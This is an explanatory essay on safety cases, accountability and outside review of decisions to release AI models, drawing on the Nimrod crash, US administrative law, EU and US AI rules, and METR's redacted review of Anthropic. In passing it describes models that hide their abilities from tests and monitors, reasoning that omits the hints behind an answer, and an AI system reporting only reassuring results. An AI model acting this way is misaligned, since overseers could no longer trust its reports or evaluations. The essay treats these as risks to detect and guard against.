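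People who give only a number have the same problem. If a panel is 95% sure that the company can take its model offline within a week, and has no other grounds for saying so, it needs to be about 99.3% sure of each part, though the number alone doesn't show this.

Low confidence in an argument is different from a high probability of disaster. If the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance of serious harm when it is wrong, the risk of serious harm from an error in the argument is 0.5%.

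### Separate lines of support

Multiplying probabilities also penalises careful writers. Suppose one company asserts with 90% confidence that it can take its model offline in a week. Another breaks the same claim into three steps and gives each 90%, which multiplies to 73%. A regulator who ranked companies by their overall figures would favour the first company, even though it had thought about the claim less.

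The result would improve if the developer had a second argument that didn't depend on the first, for example that the model can't devise new kinds of attack at all. If each argument has an 80% chance of being right and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.

But the two arguments may share a flaw. For example, a model that hides its abilities could fool both the tests and the monitoring. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that ruins both arguments, and each still has an 80% chance of being right overall, the chance that at least one is right falls to 89%. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the separate lines of support to rely on different mechanisms.

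None of these totals is reliable enough to compare with a fixed limit. Rushby (2017), who helped design the method Barrett and colleagues used, describes a test of 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. Two NASA researchers changed the inventors' own examples and got implausible results from all 12 methods.

Barrett and colleagues still found the exercise useful, because a developer can use it to see where more work would help. In their illustration, raising the 60% for detection to 90% would increase the total from about 20% to 30%. Raising the 90% for revising the safety case to 100% would add only about 2 percentage points. The developer should therefore work on detection, and this advice doesn't depend on the total being right.

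### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find this sort of hazard.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his finding that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. The people working on it widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the job as paperwork.

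BAE Systems, which did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. It then gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The Ministry of Defence team didn't read the reports carefully, and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

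Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the aircraft were ageing, and the air force had started using them more heavily.

The reports showed that BAE had left much of the work undone, which a bare verdict of "safe" would have hidden. But this detail only helps if somebody reads the reports. Three organisations had approved the safety case, so an outsider would naturally have assumed that it had been checked three times.

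*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Writers set out to argue that a system was safe instead of asking how it might be unsafe. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft produced enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices. Few people at the Nimrod aircraft's home base knew that its safety case existed. An earlier inquiry into a British rail disaster had heard many of the same complaints, so these problems were not unique to the Nimrod.

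He still calls safety cases "invaluable", but he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", make them much shorter and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. He also wanted the regulator or the armed forces to take responsibility for writing them back from industry. That last reform would be hard to copy for frontier AI, because the developer builds the model, usually runs it, and knows far more about it than any regulator.

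### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody really knows how well written safety arguments hold up. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who work on safety cases themselves, call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak" in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* The main review of whether the method works relied on published papers and interviews with practitioners. Habli et al. consider accounts of big projects that used safety cases to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

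They add that safety cases should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as writing and enforcing detailed technical standards. Safety cases also take up engineers' time that could go to other work.

Major accidents are so rare that accident counts won't soon settle whether safety cases reduce them. An industry that averages one every five years will have none in about 14% of decades, just by luck (*e*⁻² ≈ 0.14). If safety cases halved the accident rate, the industry would still have two or more accidents in about 26% of decades.

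Habli and colleagues would therefore look at earlier effects, such as whether engineers come to understand the hazards better. They suggest that a more rigorous argument might add very little for a familiar system, such as the software for an airliner's wheel brakes, but might reduce accidents with a newer one, such as an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A frontier model is much more like the unmanned aircraft. This is a reason to expect safety cases to help with AI, but no one has tested whether they do.

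The evidence is somewhat better for safety management systems, which cover all of a company's safety procedures. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* reports that several studies found significantly lower accident rates at organisations with certified systems. But the studies disagreed about which components mattered most, so they don't show that the written argument in particular reduces accidents.

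AI companies are not yet collecting the evidence needed to tell how well written safety arguments hold up. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which found that few systematically check whether their documented controls match what happens in practice. Even leading companies often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

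A company could start by recording, after every incident, including minor ones, which step of its safety case the incident contradicts, if any. This would take little effort, and after a few years the company would know which kinds of claims tend to fail. Its arguments would then have a track record somewhat like a forecaster's.

### Paid challengers and lists of open doubts

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will look for the strongest case for safety, as a defence lawyer does for a client. They propose balancing this with people whose job is to find flaws. The team would first imagine that its safety case had failed and ask what the most likely cause was. Specialists elsewhere in the company would then look for more problems, and outsiders would do the same after them.

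The best example is a missile defence system that outside reviewers found could launch by accident. One person involved credited this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The result is encouraging, but it is one success, and nobody has counted the reviews that missed something.

The comparison with a court also has a weakness, because opposing biases cancel out only if the two sides are about equally well prepared. A developer may have had months with the model and all of the data, while a challenger with a week and a summary may lose the argument even when she is right. The developer should pay her the same whatever she finds, give her the data, and let her record doubts that the developer can't delete.

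How a safety case handles recorded doubts also matters. In the method that Barrett and colleagues use, an unresolved doubt makes the step it concerns "unsupported", along with everything that depends on that step. The safety case is incomplete until somebody refutes the doubt or explicitly accepts the remaining risk. Under this rule, BAE could not have handed over the Nimrod safety case as finished. But the ministry's team called the fire hazard tolerable, and it could still have got round the rule that way.

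The rule also gives authors a reason not to look for doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers for examples of doubts and frequently found partial safety cases that didn't mention any.

Narrowing an overstated claim can remove some doubts about a safety argument. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, discusses the claim that all aircrew are qualified, which can't be true because training units have to fly with trainees. The manual suggests claiming instead that everyone is either qualified or under instruction from someone who is. An AI company that claims "no customer can get round our filters" will be wrong within days. It might be able to show that its staff usually find and block a new workaround within 48 hours, and then explain why that is fast enough.

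### Reasons that come after the conclusion

A company may also release a model for one reason and write down another without anyone lying. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that human reasoning evolved mainly for persuading others and judging their arguments. On this view, people easily find support for what they already believe and put little effort into finding fault with it, but they are much more demanding of other people's arguments.

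Part of their evidence comes from a well-known logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Only about one person in ten solves it alone, but in one experiment most groups did. In a group, people with a wrong answer have to defend it to someone who isn't attached to it.

In a later experiment, Mercier and other researchers asked people to solve reasoning problems and give arguments for their answers. They then showed the same people what looked like other participants' arguments, but one was their own. Of those who didn't notice the trick, more than half rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they judged their arguments more accurately, as well as more harshly, when they thought the arguments were someone else's.

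A safety team is therefore likely to overrate its own safety case, though it might quickly find the flaws in a competitor's. This is good evidence for having some people write an argument and others judge it. It is less reassuring about forecasts of what criminals will do, because nobody can prove a forecast the way they can prove the answer to a puzzle.

### Machine-written reasons

AI systems now write many of the documents that a safety panel might read, and the reasons they give can also differ from what produced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions, some of which contained a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that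 left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it.

Those models are much less capable than today's, so the percentages may have changed a lot. But a regulator can run the same kind of test on whatever system a company uses. She could ask the system to assess a model's risk several times, adding in half of the requests that the company hopes to launch next week. If the estimates are consistently lower in that half and the rationales never mention the launch, she should ignore the rationales.

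Machine-written arguments can also be too convincing. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI system or a human. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points on average compared with a neutral chat. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p.

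AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

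These conversations were about public policy, and a specialist with weeks to read a safety case should be harder to persuade. People who knew more about an issue did resist AI somewhat better, but it still persuaded them more than humans did. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again months later, but a board only has to stay convinced until it votes on a release.

Haddon-Cave's demand for short documents makes even more sense when a machine can add fifty plausible pages with almost no human effort. If a reviewer needs four hours to check each claim, cutting the number of claims from 37 to 12 reduces her work from 148 hours to 48. A regulator could limit how many claims the main argument may rest on and ask for the evidence separately.

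### A false reason can still be checked

Defenders of written reasons can concede that some authors don't believe their claims, thought of them after the decision or got them from a chatbot. If a company says that its model can't carry out a certain attack, a tester can still try to make the model do it, and the result doesn't depend on where the claim came from or whether its author believed it. METR could find the gaps in Anthropic's February argument without knowing anybody's motives.

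A company's real motive for releasing a model matters more when the facts change. Suppose a company releases a model because a competitor is about to release one, but writes that its monitoring is good enough. If the monitoring later fails, the company will still face pressure from the competitor and will be tempted to find another reason to keep the model available. A regulator could ask beforehand which findings would make the company withdraw the model, and hold it to the answer.

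Checking claims one at a time also won't reveal what the author left out. An AI system could search a thousand test results for the 12 most reassuring ones and report only those, accurately. Every claim would pass, but the argument would still be misleading. A challenger would need the other 988 results to catch this.

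## Who answers for the decision, and what outsiders can check

Auditing means someone outside the company can check the basis for a decision. Accountability means a particular person has to answer for the decision and may face consequences. A challenger might get all 988 results, find the misleading omission, and still not know whom to hold responsible.

A company can make someone answerable for a decision without letting outsiders check the basis for it, or the reverse. If a chief executive signs a secret risk report, the public knows whom to blame but not whether the report is any good. If a company publishes all its test results but decides on the release by anonymous vote, anyone can check the results, but nobody has to defend the decision.

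### Judging people by their method or by their results

Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for how it turned out.

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that having to answer to someone makes people more self-critical only under fairly special conditions. People need to know they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they shouldn't know what their audience wants to hear. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, and be more interested in the method than in the result. A safety team doesn't meet these conditions if it knows its chief executive wants to launch.

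In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) doubt that experimental results favouring process accountability apply to real organisations. In the experiments, people judged on process were better calibrated and less likely to keep investing in failing projects. But participants usually didn't know which methods the experimenters approved of, so they had to think broadly. Employees generally do know, and can protect themselves by following the approved method even when it is bad. Experimenters also often promised the process group an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while some outcome groups got only a cash bonus.

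*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer test from the fourth year of the IARPA forecasting tournament. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. All received 90 minutes of training. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, process, or both equally.

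Half of the process score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, about eleven for each rationale, who rated how useful it was. The table gives the Brier score of each group's average forecast, halved to match the scale used earlier:

| Judged on | Brier score | Same score as always giving the actual outcome |
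|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.139 | 63% |
| Both | 0.149 | 61% |
| Process | 0.165 | 59% |

People judged on process forecast significantly worse than the other two groups, and the gap grew over time. (A group that answered to nobody scored 0.21, but its members had joined by a different route and had no training, so this comparison is weak.)

Chang and colleagues measured how well people passed on what they knew by recording how often their rationales led readers to change their own forecasts, and whether the changes made those forecasts more accurate. People judged on process, or on both process and accuracy, did better than people judged on accuracy alone.

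This is partly because people do what earns them points, and nobody rewarded the accuracy group for being useful to readers. A company that wants informative rationales can get them by grading them. It should probably grade accuracy as well, because judging people on both reduced accuracy only slightly in this experiment.

The accuracy group also had better feedback. Its members received new scores about three times a month, while the process group learned the outcomes of events but got no detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. A safety team held accountable for catastrophes would not get such frequent scores.

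### When the outcome never arrives

Suppose Irene approves ten releases, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Jack approves ten with a 0.1% chance each. Irene has about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe across all ten (0.99¹⁰), and Jack has about a 99% chance. Ten releases without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with Jack's approvals as with Irene's. If the company pays for results, and Irene's releases come out earlier and earn more, she will probably get the larger bonus.

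The threat of punishment afterwards also deters a company less when the damage could exceed what it can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. A company worth $20 billion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is worst for the largest disasters, which a regulator most wants to prevent.

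Once an outcome is known, people may draw too strong a conclusion from it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, observe that the agencies are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats, even when nobody could have predicted the event. They call the result "accountability ping-pong". An AI regulator could easily face the same treatment, with politicians telling it to relax after a needless pause and then blaming it for relaxing after an incident. Tetlock and Mellers want rival political camps to agree on measures of accuracy beforehand. This works for events that happen often enough to score.

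A company can still judge its staff on outcomes it can observe, such as how quickly they catch misuse or how well they predict the next model's test results. But it has to judge how they handle catastrophic risk mainly by the process they follow.

### A number that belongs to nobody

A panel of 31 specialists has a median estimate of 2%. If one of them had answered 50% instead of 1%, the median would have risen only to the next answer up, 2.5%. After an accident, each panellist could truthfully say that her answer had made hardly any difference. The organiser could say that he only collected the answers, and the chief executive could say that she followed the experts. Political theorists call this difficulty in assigning responsibility the problem of many hands.

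A market makes it even harder to say who answers for the decision, because traders may be anonymous and nobody asked them whether to release anything. A written argument at least has an author, although the Nimrod's three approvals showed that people can sign a document they haven't read.

The remedy is to make one named person responsible for relying on the panel's estimate. She would write down why she trusts this panel on this question, what standard she is applying and how she handled dissent. She needn't be a better forecaster than the panel, and nobody should punish her merely because a 2% risk came true. But she should notice problems such as a badly worded question or half the panel owning shares in the company.

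### Reasons that a court can test

American federal agencies have worked under a duty to give reasons for decades. Two Supreme Court cases show what it involves.

In the 1940s, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let a utility company's managers benefit fully from shares they had bought during its reorganisation, citing earlier court rulings on the duties of people in positions of trust. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that those rulings didn't support the SEC's order. The government also pointed to the SEC's experience with such dealings, but the Court refused to uphold the order on a ground the SEC hadn't relied on. The SEC then reached the same result, this time justifying it by its own experience and the purposes of the statute, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

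The other case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned a federal agency's rule that new cars have either airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. Manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, mostly a type that people could detach and leave detached. The agency concluded that the rule might save few lives and dropped it. The Court found this arbitrary because the agency hadn't considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags. A narrower majority added that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly, since a belt that fastens itself protects everyone who doesn't bother to detach it.

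A court applying these cases asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem, and explained how the evidence connects to the choice. It doesn't ask whether it would have made the same decision. It judges the reasons the agency gave at the time, so lawyers can't supply better ones later.

Suppose a federal regulator blocks an AI model because a prediction market puts the risk of a serious incident at 7%, above a limit of 5%. The developer sues, and asks whether the regulator considered a release to vetted customers only. The market price doesn't show whether it did, which evidence the traders relied on, or whether they considered this model's safeguards. A 9 to 4 vote by an expert committee would leave the same questions unanswered. The Food and Drug Administration often asks outside experts to vote on a new drug, but it makes the decision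 itself.

The regulator could do better by defending the method in advance. In *Heckler v. Campbell*, also from 1983, the Court let the government use a published table to decide whether people claiming disability benefits could do other work, instead of hearing an expert on available jobs in every case. An AI regulator could publish a rule that it will pause any model with a forecast above 5%, along with evidence that the forecasts are well calibrated and its reasons for choosing 5%. In each case, it would then only have to show that it had applied the rule properly. But the forecasts would need a good record on similar questions, and none exists for rare AI disasters.

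After *State Farm*, the government reconsidered and in 1984 issued a new rule that led to automatic belts and airbags, which suggests that this duty can change decisions. But the SEC's second attempt seems to show that agencies can also respond by writing better excuses. Courts defer heavily to agencies on predictions at the edge of science, so weak reasoning about AI might survive review. The duty also applies only to agencies, so when a company decides to release a model, no court reviews its reasons in this way.

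### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to give reasons of this kind. Signing it is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must describe and justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It normally makes that decision using measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add risk estimates.

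Before release, the company must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, including its safety margins. The company must also say under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold, how it made the decision and whether outsiders contributed.

The Code also allows companies to use aggregates. Companies must estimate when they expect a model to reach the next risk tier, and they may draw on pooled forecasts and surveys to do so. They must still justify these estimates and state their assumptions, so a median can serve as evidence but can't replace the justification. The Code lists expert panels among the sources of information about a risk. It also calls for the probability and severity of harm, which companies can express in words or numbers.

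California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how they review those assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. They must follow the framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't have to show that the risk is acceptable. A company could apparently comply by writing that it will follow its panel's median and then doing so.

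New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar core requirements. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. None of the three sets a maximum probability of harm.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two versions after an accident. The Code's justifications go to the AI Office, so the European public will see summaries at most.

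### What an outsider can check

An auditor needs different things depending on whether a company relied on a bare number or on an argument:

| Part to check | Fault it might reveal | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Number:** question and answer options | Leading phrases, or options too coarse to use | The questionnaire |
| **Number:** panel | Conflicts of interest, or dropouts who held one view | Lists of people invited and people who answered |
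| **Number:** pooling rule | A formula picked to suit the result | Every first answer, and a dated copy of the rule |
| **Number:** past scores | Poor calibration | Old forecasts on similar questions |
| **Argument:** premises | A false claim | Often access to the model |
| **Argument:** evidence | Weak tests, or results that don't support the claim | Test data |
| **Argument:** reasoning | A missing step | Only the argument |
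| **Argument:** omissions | Unfavourable results left out | Everything the author could have used |

Checking an aggregated number is mostly clerical work. A competent auditor could finish it in days, and a company could publish nearly all of the material needed without revealing trade secrets, but companies seldom do. METR, for example, had to get the questionnaire behind Anthropic's February staff survey privately.

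But a number can pass all four checks and still be wrong, because the panellists may all have relied on the same broken test. Checking an argument can uncover that test, though it takes longer and requires someone who understands the subject. Three of the four checks on an argument may also require material that the company wants to keep secret.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an outsider can check with unusually good access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR saw both benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews, and that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

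METR's access had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

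The public part of the evidence is a composite of many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks, the estimate falls anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so these figures alone can't show whether the company has crossed it.

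METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run them.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts among the things it saw but couldn't describe. It admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

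That reliance matters because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team might have read it differently. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this project, had to judge from the redacted version when writing *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

The published parts did attract useful criticism. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% using a model in which progress depends on research labour and on computing power for experiments:

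progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and computing power a factor of 1.37. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand both together, which would bring AI's direct share below 50%. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that does not cover computing power for experiments. Readers can dispute the exponents or the assumption about expansion, but outsiders cannot tell whether the redacted evidence already addresses Tadepalli's argument.

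A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for METR's full report in late November. White (2026) refused for Anthropic on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the details could help other developers go faster. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. Byrne pointed out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence, but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

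### Scores or trusted reviewers

Someone who favours aggregates could say that the redactions support their case. Anthropic removed much of METR's argument but left in the estimate of "about twice". If the public can't see the evidence, it might do better to rely on people with inside access who publish probabilities and build a record that anyone can score.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes would work for some questions. METR could publish monthly forecasts of Anthropic's next benchmark results or release dates, and after a year or two outsiders would know how far to trust it on those. But no later event will show whether AI caused 80% of the speedup, so forecasting scores alone aren't enough to decide whether a threshold that depends on causes has been met.

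Companies can keep numbers secret too. Forecasts were among the things METR saw but couldn't describe, presumably because competitors could learn what is possible from a precise forecast of a future model. So a company may withhold the predictions most worth scoring.

The alternative is for a reviewer to read the secret argument on the public's behalf. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for this approach. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants evaluators who have expertise and hold no equity in the company.

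*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, it has close social ties to the people it reviews, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. An accountant would normally have to step aside from auditing people she had lived with or dated.

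METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate, and in November it said that the August report had understated the speedup. It also disclosed that one member of the November team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But companies can still revoke METR's access, however well it behaves. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and a reviewer with that worry may soften a sentence without noticing.

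Anthropic's agreement with METR's conclusions is weaker evidence for them than it might seem, because it isn't obvious which answer the company would have preferred. A high estimate makes regulation more likely, but it may also please investors.

For threshold decisions, secrecy is a better argument for trusted reviewers than for scored numbers, because these decisions depend heavily on causal claims that no outcome will settle. But a public body should choose the reviewers and guarantee their access, and a second team should see the same evidence and write its conclusions before reading the first team's. If METR and a team chosen by Parliament separately arrived at "about twice", readers would depend much less on METR's judgement. Scored forecasts could help the public body decide whom to appoint.

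Redactions could also expire. A training method that would help a competitor today will probably be common knowledge within a couple of years. Anthropic could deposit the full report with a regulator now and agree to a publication date. METR's reviewers would then write knowing that other experts would eventually check their reading of the evidence.
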